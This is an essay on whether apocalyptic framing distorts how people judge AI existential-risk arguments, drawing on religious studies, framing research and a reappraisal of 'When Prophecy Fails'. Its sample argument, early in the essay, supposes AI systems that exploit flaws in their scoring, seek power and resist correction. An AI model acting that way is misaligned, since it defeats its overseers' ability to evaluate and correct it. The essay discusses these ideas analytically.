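# Does Apocalyptic Framing Change How AI Risk Arguments Are Judged?

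## What is secular apocalyptic framing, and when would it count as a bias?

Apocalyptic framing presents a claim as news that the present order will soon end, abruptly and completely. The framing is secular when the claim does not depend on a god or revelation for its truth. Religious prophets have spoken this way since antiquity, and in modern times people have used similar language about nuclear war, epidemics, the climate and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI researchers argue that machines could soon surpass people at almost everything and that human extinction could follow. Because this argument resembles earlier predictions of the end, listeners might believe it more than its content deserves, because the story grips them, or less, because they know of many prophets who were wrong.

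The association between AI and apocalypse is recent. In *How 'apocalypse' became a secular as well as religious idea*, Bleich and Star (2024) collected articles containing the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" from three large American newspapers, published between 1980 and 2023. After they excluded pieces on religion and entertainment, 9,380 articles remained that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was almost absent through 2015, but in 2023 it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war for the first time. The count records only that the words occurred together, so it doesn't distinguish columnists who fear an AI apocalypse from those who mock such talk.

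### Apocalyptic, millenarian, secular

The Greek word *apokalypsis* meant revelation or disclosure. It appears at the start of the last book of the Christian Bible, and the disasters described there gave the word its later sense of catastrophe. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, traces this looser usage back to 1894, when John Swinton wrote of "prophecies of approaching apocalypse". The entry's working definition covers belief in either the destruction of the world or the radical transformation of the social, political or religious order.

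Millenarianism is the belief that a total transformation of the world is coming, often with a perfect age to follow. The name refers to the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars now apply it to movements in many religions. In *Millenarism*, Yonina Talmon (1968) used it for movements that expect "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation", and added that they picture the change as revolutionary and catastrophic. Talmon used "total" to mean complete transformation rather than improvement, and "ultimate" to mean irreversible.

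Without salvation, Talmon's list has three features. Imminence is the claim that the change will come soon. Discontinuity is the claim that it will be abrupt, so past trends are a poor guide. Transformation is the claim that it will affect everything and cannot be undone. Secular versions often leave out salvation anyway. Bleich and Star observe that in everyday secular use, an apocalypse is a disaster people hope to prevent. Some religious versions are similar. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) lists an "avertive" type, in which the right human response can still prevent the catastrophe.

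In *The Parable of Hillside* (2022), Ben Jones calls apocalyptic thought secular when it expects human beings or nature, rather than God, to bring about the change. Friedrich Engels, for example, expected an economic crisis to destroy capitalism and clear the way for an ideal society. But Jones also thinks that scholars use the label far too freely. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of the same book, Jones criticizes the common inference that religion influenced a secular text because the text, like religious apocalypses, contains images of catastrophe. Those images could have another source. Jones also revives a complaint that the philosopher Hans Blumenberg made in the 1960s, that people use labels of this kind to discredit modern ideas by associating them with beliefs that seem bizarre.

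An argument's historical origins matter little to how listeners judge it. A forecast can remind someone of Revelation even if its author never read the Bible, and the resemblance may still affect whether that person believes it. "Apocalyptic" therefore describes only the form of a message here, whatever its origin and whether or not the message is true. "Genre" is broader and means the familiar kind of story or speech that an argument resembles, as distinct from its premises and evidence. Blumenberg's complaint is still relevant to listeners because it implies that people other than the speaker can supply an apocalyptic frame. An editor can do so by putting "apocalypse" above a dry technical forecast, and a critic can do so by calling the forecast a doomsday prophecy.

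### One argument, two tellings

The argument at issue concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its proponents disagree about dates and odds, and they state it in many versions. A compact one has five premises:

1. Within ten years, developers will probably build AI systems that do nearly all important intellectual work better than people, AI research included.
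2. Once such systems carry out AI research, progress could speed up so sharply that past trends would be a poor guide to it.
3. No known training method reliably gives an AI system the goals that its developers intend.
4. A capable system with unintended goals would tend to gain power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. A system that did this, and was capable enough, could kill everyone or take control permanently.

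The conclusion is that AI poses a serious existential risk, and poses it soon. (The ten years are a placeholder, and the example works with other dates.) Proponents usually bring some evidence along with the premises. Two common items are that the measured abilities of AI systems have kept rising, and that systems in training have learned to exploit flaws in the way developers score them. An engineer might tell it like this:

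> AI systems' measured abilities have kept rising, and within ten years they will probably do nearly all important intellectual work, including AI research, better than people. Progress could then speed up sharply, and past trends would be a poor guide. No known training method reliably gives a system the goals its developers intend, and some systems have already learned to exploit flaws in their scoring. A capable system with the wrong goals would tend to gain power and resist correction. If it were capable enough, it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

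Someone with a taste for the pulpit could put the same case in these words:

> The age of human mastery is probably in its last ten years. Machines are coming that will surpass us in nearly every labor of the mind, even the making of better machines, and they rise higher with each new measurement. When they come, the break with all we have known could be sudden, and our past will be a poor guide to what lies beyond. No one knows how to bind them to our purposes. Already some have learned to cheat the tests we set them. A mighty machine with the wrong purpose would reach for power and fight those who tried to correct it. If it were mighty enough, it could bring the end of humankind, or end our say over our own fate forever.

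Both versions contain the five premises and the two items of evidence, but they don't match perfectly. "Mastery" can mean being the best at the work, which is premise 1, or being in charge, which comes only in premise 5. "Cheat" suggests an intention that "exploit flaws" does not. Most preachers would also find "The break could be sudden" too weak and prefer "will be", but that change would alter premise 2, and the two versions would no longer have the same content.

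The three apocalyptic features appear in premises 1, 2 and 5. Premises 3 and 4 are not especially apocalyptic, but the argument fails without them, because powerful systems that reliably did what their developers intended would not cause disaster in this way. A listener who judges the argument by its genre can therefore accept or reject it without having thought about the two premises that connect powerful AI with disaster.

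### Why a reaction to the framing may be a reaction to the content

Imminence, discontinuity and transformation are features of apocalyptic style, but they are also factual claims. Someone who worries more on hearing "within ten years" than "within three centuries" is responding to information. Removing the imminence from premise 1 would make it a different premise. A speaker can change only the imagery, the rhythm and the choice among near-synonyms without changing the argument.

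Research on political communication distinguishes equivalence frames, which give the same content in different words (two-thirds of voters support a policy, or one-third oppose it), from emphasis frames, which bring out different aspects of an issue, such as the moral or the economic costs of homelessness (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). The engineer's and the preacher's versions are meant to be equivalent. Much real talk of AI apocalypse is probably closer to emphasis framing, because the speaker says a lot about extinction and little about training methods. Emphasis frames also made up about nine in ten of the frames in the political experiments that Brugman and a colleague reviewed. When such a frame changes minds, the cause may simply be that the two groups of participants received different facts.

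Even when two wordings are logically equivalent, it can be hard to call a framing effect a bias. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that equivalent wordings can carry different information, because speakers do not choose their words at random. In one experiment they describe, participants read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, then reported its record to a manager. Those with the impressive team were more likely to report the number of successes than those with the unimpressive team. A manager who thinks better of a team with "30 successes out of 50" than of one with "20 failures out of 50" is therefore responding to real evidence. Many people seem to accept this on reflection. When McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should let a doctor's choice between "80% cured"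 and "20% remain sick" influence her, just over half of the participants thought that doing so would be in her interest.

The preacher's telling could leak information in the same way. It suggests that the speaker is deeply alarmed, which is informative if the speaker knows the field. It may also suggest that the speaker is a crank or has something to sell. Neither inference is foolish in ordinary life. In an experiment, where chance decides who reads which version, the wording reveals nothing about the speaker, but participants are used to conversations in which it does. McKenzie and colleagues therefore distinguish "errors", which are violations of a norm in the laboratory, from "mistakes", which are consequential misjudgments outside it, and finding an error is not enough to establish a mistake.

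They also discuss values that people hold only roughly. Someone who would pay between $10 and $20 for a hat, with no exact figure in mind, might choose differently under different descriptions without making a mistake. Their argument is about choice, but it plausibly extends to belief. A person who has never put a number on the danger from AI may find anything from 2 to 15 percent reasonable. A shift within that range is poor evidence of bias, but a jump from 2 to 60 percent would be hard to excuse on these grounds.

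### Bias as a change beyond what the content justifies

Credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as no rain has a credence of 50 percent in rain. Argument quality is how strongly an argument's premises and evidence support its conclusion. A framing bias is a change in credence, caused by the framing, that goes beyond what the content justifies. "Content" here includes whatever the wording reliably indicates about the speaker, because otherwise the manager who picked up a real clue would count as biased.

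Three more terms help in working out what the content justifies. A base rate is how often claims or events of a given kind have turned out true or happened. If a river has flooded in 5 of the past 100 years, the base rate is 5 percent a year. A reference class is the set of past cases one groups a new case with to find a base rate. One could group the AI argument with prophecies of the end of the world, none of which has come true, or with engineers' warnings about their own technology, some of which have. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A smoke alarm that sounds on 90 percent of nights with a fire and on 1 percent of nights without one has a likelihood ratio of 90.

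Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer's telling leaves a listener with a credence of 10 percent in catastrophe (odds of 1 to 9), and that the argument supports exactly this. Suppose also that speakers of this sort are twice as likely to use apocalyptic language if the danger is real as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the preacher's telling justifies a credence of about 18 percent. A listener who ends at 40 percent shows inflation, an excess of about 22 points. If such language instead comes mostly from cranks, and is only half as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the justified credence is about 5 percent. A listener who drops to 1 percent then shows dismissal, the same fault in the other direction. Anyone who accuses a listener of bias assumes some such ratio, usually without stating it.

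Inflation and dismissal are changes in belief in a single argument. A framing could also affect how people compare arguments. Suppose researchers write a strong version of the AI argument and a weak one, in which premise 3, for instance, rests on a single anecdote. They then present each version in both tellings. The table gives invented average credences, assuming the wording reveals nothing about the speaker.

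| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain telling | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Apocalyptic telling, upward level shift | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Apocalyptic telling, downward level shift | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Apocalyptic telling, loss of discrimination | 30% | 30% | none |

A level shift raises or lowers belief in strong and weak arguments alike, and listeners can still tell which is better. Loss of discrimination makes listeners worse at telling them apart. In the bottom row, the overall average is 30 percent, the same as for the plain telling, so a study that compared only the overall averages would find no effect. A study that tested only the strong argument would find a ten-point fall, and one that tested only the weak argument would find a ten-point rise. Researchers could easily mistake either result for a level shift.

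Psychologists who study misinformation make almost the same division using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true information from false, from an overall threshold for judging information true. A loss of discrimination resembles a fall in truth sensitivity, and a level shift resembles a move in the threshold. The paper adds a third factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's views. This bias could easily mislead a researcher here, because if people who already fear AI overrate the preacher's telling and people who find the fear silly dismiss it, the mean rating may stay the same even though both groups misjudge it. The comparison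 with misinformation is limited because researchers can check whether a news story is real but have no comparable check for the AI risk argument. A test of discrimination therefore has to rely on judgments of argument quality, about which informed people disagree.

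## How closely do AI risk arguments follow the apocalyptic pattern?

AI risk arguments and religious apocalypses both involve an imminent break with the past that transforms the world, but so would a correct warning about an approaching asteroid. Scholars of apocalyptic speech usually mean a fuller pattern, in which the present world is corrupt, some force steers the coming crisis, and a perfect age follows. Warnings that AI could kill everyone fit only part of that pattern, and promises of an AI paradise often fit it better.

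### Time, evil and authority

Many researchers have explained belief in the end of the world by the believers' circumstances, such as class conflict, a recent disaster or a kind of mass pathology. In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), Stephen O'Leary, a scholar of communication, looked instead at the arguments believers had heard. He saw no single cause behind all apocalyptic movements, but much similarity in how their members talked. In *Ends and Means*, a review of the book, Berger reports that O'Leary wanted scholars to consider that people are "actually persuaded by apocalyptic arguments".

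According to Reilly's (2001) review of the book in *The Long View*, O'Leary holds that apocalyptic speakers address three topics: evil, time and authority. They explain why the world contains so much suffering, when it will stop, and why anyone should believe them. Their answers support one another. God permits evil for now, but evil will end when time does, and the final accounting will justify what people suffered. For the earliest Christians, the evil was probably the devil's malice working through the Roman Empire, the time was very near, and the authority was direct prophecy.

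Apocalyptic arguments can draw their authority from reasoning rather than visions. Around 1830, William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York, calculated from numbers in the Old Testament prophets and the Book of Revelation that Christ would return in about 1843. Anyone who accepted that those numbers encoded dates could follow the calculation, and Miller and his colleagues invited criticism and answered it in print. O'Leary contrasts him with Hal Lindsey, a bestselling American author of the late twentieth century. Lindsey reasoned that a biblical generation lasts about 40 years and that the last one began with the founding of Israel in 1948, so believers might rise to heaven in 1988. O'Leary thought this argument much weaker than Miller's, even if one grants the premises. Some apocalyptic arguments can therefore be better reasoned than others, even when all of them are wrong.

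O'Leary also distinguishes a tragic "frame" from a comic one. In tragedy, good and evil characters move toward a catastrophe that no one can prevent. In comedy, people are foolish or mistaken rather than wicked, and they may learn better in time. O'Leary prefers the comic frame because people who think the final disaster is inevitable are tempted to give up. In 1997 he pointed to two dangers that arise because the apocalyptic form is persuasive. The public may misjudge urgent warnings because they follow the patterns of prophecy, and it may dismiss valid threats for the same reason.

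Berger complains that this account leaves out desire, and thinks any theory of apocalypse must explain why people long for the world to end. O'Leary himself described Miller as writing about the Second Coming with an "intensity that verges on the orgasmic". The complaint is relevant to AI because some people long for the great changes it could bring and others dread them, though both may expect them in the same year.

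*The Paradox of Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (Jones, 2022) uses a stricter definition, based on four beliefs from Revelation: that the present is corrupt, that a crisis is coming, that God (or, in secular versions, some human or natural force) guides the crisis, and that a lasting utopia will follow. Jones contrasts this outlook with what the theologian Jürgen Moltmann calls "exterminism", the expectation of mass death with no redemption. A bare prediction of human extinction is therefore not apocalyptic by Jones's definition, because nothing good comes out of the crisis, but it is by CenSAMM's looser one, which covers either destruction or radical transformation. Much of the disagreement over whether AI warnings are apocalyptic is probably due to people using different definitions.

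### The case for a close fit

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made an early and detailed case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that talk about AI follows the fuller pattern. He identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books about robots and AI, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

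*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the beliefs of Moravec and Kurzweil with those of religious apocalypticism. Both men feel alienated by the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, which Moravec calls a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Their new world is cyberspace, which people will enter by uploading, or copying their minds into machines. There they can live forever and even bring back the dead as simulations. Progress takes the place of God in bringing this world about. Kurzweil appeals to a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. Geraci adds that Moravec and Kurzweil regard the transition as both inevitable and morally good, so what he calls "Apocalyptic AI" is mostly optimistic.

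He also claims that such beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. His main comparison is with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. Geraci thinks Shinto and Buddhism helped the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life without any story of escape from the body. This suggests that religious surroundings influence the stories people tell about machines, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Jones's warning against inferring religious influence from likeness alone applies here too. Jones asks in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* for explicit references to religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas as evidence of influence. Kurzweil partly meets that standard, since he describes his work as a "spiritual quest" and refers to the need for a new religion,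 but neither remark shows that he got his forecast from Revelation.

Similar hopes and fears have appeared in communities as well as in books. In 2016, at a small conference in Britain for transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology, one speaker told an audience of mostly young men that they had an urgent duty to end suffering. Participants then discussed a future among the stars for beings who might no longer be recognizably human. When a visitor remarked that their search for an ultimate moral truth sounded religious, they strongly denied it. In 2010, a member of LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to build it. Other members said they had heard much the same in Sunday school, and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the topic.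 Unlike the usual argument for AI risk, this story includes a last judgment in which the unfaithful are punished.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) attempts the most complete match between AI risk arguments and the apocalyptic pattern. Thelot says most millenarian stories have six stages: a soiled present, a prophecy, a tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a supernatural rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, and AI will free us from them. Before that, people will lose their jobs, society will be in upheaval, and a superintelligence that doesn't share human values could end the species. A few technologists then solve that problem, and abundance and digital immortality follow.

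Every stage of the apocalyptic pattern has a counterpart in writing about AI, but it would be hard to find anyone who believes the whole story. The flawed body, the promised escape and the final abundance come from optimists, while the warning of extinction comes largely from people who want those optimists to slow down or stop. Thelot acknowledges that optimists are building the technology, but still writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive. People who campaign to prevent the cataclysm don't believe that paradise requires it.

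The scheme is also very broad. Thelot counts scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second as a secular form of divine intervention, and by that rule almost any successful response to a serious danger would be a kind of salvation. Thelot also concludes that the likeness makes AI warnings less important for policy, but this would need a separate argument about what resemblance proves.

### Two books, feature by feature

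A single text makes a fairer test than a composite. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is among the most uncompromising popular statements of the AI risk argument. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to agree to prevent anyone from building one. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), followed by *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, is more hopeful. The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence very rapidly surpasses ours and people become able to upload their minds. The table compares *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The Singularity Is Near* with Revelation, following Jones's reading of Revelation and Geraci's reading of Kurzweil.

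| | Revelation | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *The Singularity Is Near* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Soon | Perhaps soon, no date | Within decades |
| Threshold | The fall of "Babylon", meaning Rome | The first superintelligence | The Singularity |
| Stakes | All of creation | Every human life | Humanity, then the universe |
| What is wrong now | A cruel and idolatrous empire | Developers are building what they can't control | Bodies limit minds and then die |
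| Ground for belief | A vision from God | How AI systems work and how developers train them | Long-run trends in technology |
| Can people prevent it? | No | Yes, by not building it | No, and they shouldn't want to |
| Who survives? | The faithful | No one | Those who upload, perhaps the dead as well |
| What follows? | A perfect kingdom | A world without people | Life without bodily limits |

All three texts have a threshold and total stakes, but the match on nearness is looser than critics sometimes suggest. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, regards the existential-risk thesis mainly as an ideological distraction. He claims that both Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, a dated scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete "within the next decade". Yudkowsky and Soares write with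 urgency, but they treat the date as hard to predict and do not set one. El Louadi's summary thus gives their book a deadline, which is part of the apocalyptic pattern. Readers who knew the book only through that summary would think it closer to Miller's 1843 prediction than it is.

One apparent difference between a forecast and a prophecy is that a forecast states its uncertainty. This distinguishes the five-premise version of the argument, which uses "probably" and "could", from Revelation. It is less useful with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which expresses uncertainty about when superintelligence will come but great confidence about what would follow. The title leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence but treats everyone's death as certain if someone does. In O'Leary's terms, the book is comic until someone builds it, because people may still see their mistake,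 and tragic from then on.

In Revelation people have no such choice, because God has already settled how the crisis will end. But other religious prophecies are conditional. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the city repents, and God spares it. CenSAMM calls beliefs of this sort "avertive". Yudkowsky and Soares's view that catastrophe can be prevented therefore distinguishes them from Revelation and Kurzweil, but not from prophecy in general.

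A firmer difference is that AI risk arguments do not rely on revelation, though Miller's case complicates this. He too offered a public, step-by-step argument, but unlike a forecaster, he started from sacred numbers that no observation could have corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers train AI systems, which researchers can investigate and perhaps change. Few readers can check such claims themselves, however. Many will rely on the standing of the experts who endorse or reject them, much as some of Miller's audience presumably relied on the learned ministers who took up his ideas.

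AI risk arguments differ most from the apocalyptic pattern in how they treat evil. For O'Leary, the apocalypse explains why God tolerates suffering, because in the end the guilty are punished and the faithful rewarded. Extinction by AI would bring no such justice, since it would kill the people who gave the warning along with those who ignored it. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone being wicked, because a machine with unintended goals is just as dangerous when its developers are kind. Moynihan makes the same distinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends morality permanently and leaves a physical cosmos with no tendency to realize human values. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, considers it a distinctly modern idea.

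Kurzweil's book comes closer to Jones's four beliefs. It describes a defective present, a force that guides history, a fairly mild crisis and a lasting perfect age, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe a catastrophe with no redemption. The hopeful arguments may even have a chosen few, since Thelot suspects that only people who can afford the technologies of escape will get to use them.

The public often hears the promise and the warning together. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the paired stories of salvation and apocalypse create an illusion that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) is "urgent and unavoidable", whether or not it is technically feasible. This is a plausible guess, but only a study of audiences could confirm it. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's message poorly, because their proposal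 makes sense only if people can avoid building such a system.

### Does history have a destination?

Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, finds it "trite" by now to compare AI talk with millenarian movements, since many cultures have had them. He thinks Western AI debates have inherited a more specifically Christian conviction that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or imminent, and that reaching it may endanger everything human. "Perfect" here means complete rather than good, as in a perfect storm.

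His leading example is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. Teilhard came to believe that technological civilization was forming a planetary brain and that the next stage of intelligence would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Today's accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often describe a similar destiny in thermodynamic terms. The most extreme would welcome humanity's replacement by its successor.

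Christians, too, disagreed about whether to hurry toward perfection. In the fourth century, the theologian Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a radical medieval movement, tried to embody the divine by rejecting moral restraint. Moynihan calls such people the spiritual accelerationists of their day.

People who worry about AI safety, by contrast, want to avert the outcome. This difference also affects how they reason. Someone who expects superintelligence because companies are competing to build it would have a reason to revise the forecast if governments halted the competition. Someone who believes that intelligence is destined to outgrow humankind could regard the same halt as a short delay. A reader can therefore learn more by asking what would make an author withdraw a prediction than by counting apocalyptic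 images. Kurzweil is hard to classify because he supports his law with historical trends, which new data could contradict, but also describes exponential growth as a necessary result of the law.

Moynihan also finds religious parallels in thinking about AI safety. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined an all-powerful God who was not bound by human ideas of order. They distinguished what God could do from what God had ordained, and Moynihan compares this with the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. Some people who fear AI also hope that an aligned system would end all serious disagreement and help fill the universe with conscious life. Their view follows the full apocalyptic pattern, because they expect that averting the catastrophe would open the way to something like a millennium.

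The medieval parallel is striking, but it is weak evidence that AI risk arguments descend from medieval thought. Some seven centuries separate the two, and anyone who thinks for long about a being of unlimited power will probably wonder whether it is good, even without having read Ockham. The hope for a final, perfect answer is stronger evidence of descent, because nothing in the argument for AI risk requires it.

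### Löwith and Blumenberg

The background to Moynihan's essay is a German dispute about the modern world in general. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is a secular form of eschatology, the religious doctrine of the last things. Jews and Christians had taught people to see time as a line leading to an ideal end. He thought modern people had kept this view but forgotten where it came from. He wrote that "we are still Jews and Christians", however little we think of ourselves that way. Other scholars of the period were making similar claims about communism and Nazism, but Löwith's was more unsettling because it also applied to ordinary liberal faith in a better future. Moynihan points out that the charge would be damaging to an age that claimed to have broken with religious dogma and to rely on its own reasoning.

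Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964, and again in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). One of his objections was that in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extrapolate from something already present to a future that arises within history. Jones notes that not all scholars of eschatology accept this distinction. The political theorist Judith Shklar made a related objection in 1965, arguing that communists were not millenarians, since they never promised eternal salvation.

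Blumenberg's test gives a mixed result for AI. The premise that AI will soon outdo people at intellectual work extends an existing trend, as progress does. The premise that progress could then speed up until past trends are a poor guide sounds more like an event breaking into history. But this break would come from inside history, because engineers would cause it by building the machines. Proponents also explain how it would happen, with AI systems doing AI research. By Blumenberg's criterion, this is an unusually abrupt form of progress without the outside intervention he thought essential to eschatology.

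Blumenberg also gave a different account of where the idea of progress came from. In Moynihan's summary, the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive during the Middle Ages, and people gradually began to see history as something they made themselves, through accumulated insights and inventions. They developed the idea of progress from this experience. But Christianity had accustomed them to ask what history as a whole was for, and once its answer no longer convinced them, they expected the idea of progress to supply one. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", and it explains how a reasonable belief, such as that medicine tends to improve, can grow into a theory of history's final goal. On this view, the modest belief is still legitimate even though the theory built on it promises too much.

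Even if ideas about AI risk descend from religious ones, that would not show that they are false. Astronomers inherited centuries of observations from people who also practiced astrology, and this did not make the observations less accurate. Descent can still be a reason to look for exaggeration in particular places. Moynihan calls ideas like existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" for filling the gaps that older religions left. He suspects that he overreached in this way at the end of his own book on extinction, when he wrote about an ultimate triumph of intellect over nature. He still regards the risks from AI as real and possibly extreme, and takes the religious echoes as a reason to describe the risks more carefully.

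## What does research on millenarian belief show about how people handle evidence?

The best-known claim about failed prophecy is that it makes believers more fervent, but documents from the original researchers' files now cast doubt on most of the story behind it. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago whose members expected a great flood on December 21, 1954, and a rescue by flying saucers shortly before it. According to the book, when neither came, the most committed members kept their belief, and a group that had never cared much about recruiting suddenly wanted to spread its message. If people usually react this way, contrary evidence could do little to correct an apocalyptic belief and might even help it spread.

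Festinger explained the reaction by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can't easily admit that it was false. He can make excuses for the failure, and he can look for converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists the theory's five conditions. Members must hold the belief with deep conviction and must have done things for it that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and there must be undeniable evidence that it did. Members also need the support of other believers.

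These conditions limit how far the theory applies to ordinary listeners. Someone who reads an article about AI catastrophe has usually given up nothing for the idea and belongs to no group that shares it, and AI forecasters can revise their dates before those dates arrive. Even if the book were accurate, it would describe only people who had committed their lives to a message.

### Dorothy Martin's group

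Dorothy Martin, whom the book calls Marian Keech, led the group. She was a housewife who believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand as she wrote down their messages. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at a Michigan university's health center, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. On the last night, Martin several times sent her followers rushing outside to meet saucers that never came. Early the next morning she wrote what became known as the Christmas message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned most reporters away now telephoned the newspapers. These calls were the book's main evidence that the members had begun to recruit.

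Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. In April 1954 Martin wrote down messages that told her to spread the news. Others assigned Lillian to send copies to every flying saucer club she could reach and Charles to organize the publicity. Charles sent out an announcement in August, and the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, including plans for a book of Martin's teachings, and printed a second letter in October. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients published the August announcement.

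The researchers' own notes also describe recruiting before the flood date. Festinger and Schachter watched members tell five teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, and called it "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". On December 18, Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". This note is weaker evidence against the book, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once and the authors could count that as a first disappointment. But the authors were inconsistent about what counted as recruiting. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots, which the book treated as part of a pattern of minimal recruiting. Yet it presented the hour and a half Martin spent with an Air Force sergeant on December 18 as a sign of intense effort.

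The group soon broke up. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day found no leadership and no sign of recruitment. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and within two years she was saying that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the flood prediction and do not repeat the Christmas message. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted or that they promoted the prophecy afterward.

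"Recanted" is a strong word for what Martin did. She had sent people outside to meet the saucers, so in her later remark she was denying that she had ever held the belief, which is easier than admitting it was wrong. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". This is a halfhearted attempt to rescue the prophecy by reinterpreting it, much as dissonance theory would predict. Kelly also concedes that members acted for several days as if the Christmas message were true. The documents count most strongly against the book's claims that faith in the prophecy lasted and that recruiting rose sharply.

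They also show how much the researchers interfered. Martin's followers regarded Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, as spiritually important, and he encouraged this. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead gave a long speech about everything he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken took the speech as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and began to write the Christmas message. The two most striking displays of persistent faith that night therefore came after a researcher's prompting.

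Other observers interfered too. Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer, invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin treated it as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked messages from extraterrestrials for another member. When a psychologist came to check on the welfare of the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop investigating. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group. With so many observers posing as believers, no one can say how the real believers would have behaved on their own.

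Kelly concludes that the authors deliberately misled their readers. The charge looks strong for one episode. As an example of faith surviving the failure, the book describes a believer who would not open a sealed box of Martin's papers even to get his own documents back, but the notes suggest that one of the paid observers had the box. Festinger also changed the story within a year. The 1956 book counts only eight heavily committed people among 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, whereas his *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) describes a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely". It is harder to tell whether the three men knew that their main thesis was false. They had recorded facts that contradicted it, but people can overlook such facts when they are sure of a theory.

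Some scholars think that Kelly claims too much. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Gulyas accepts that Festinger's study had ethical problems but doubts that they weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much. An earlier article, *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), criticized scholars for judging Festinger's work only by whether believers recruit after a prophecy fails.

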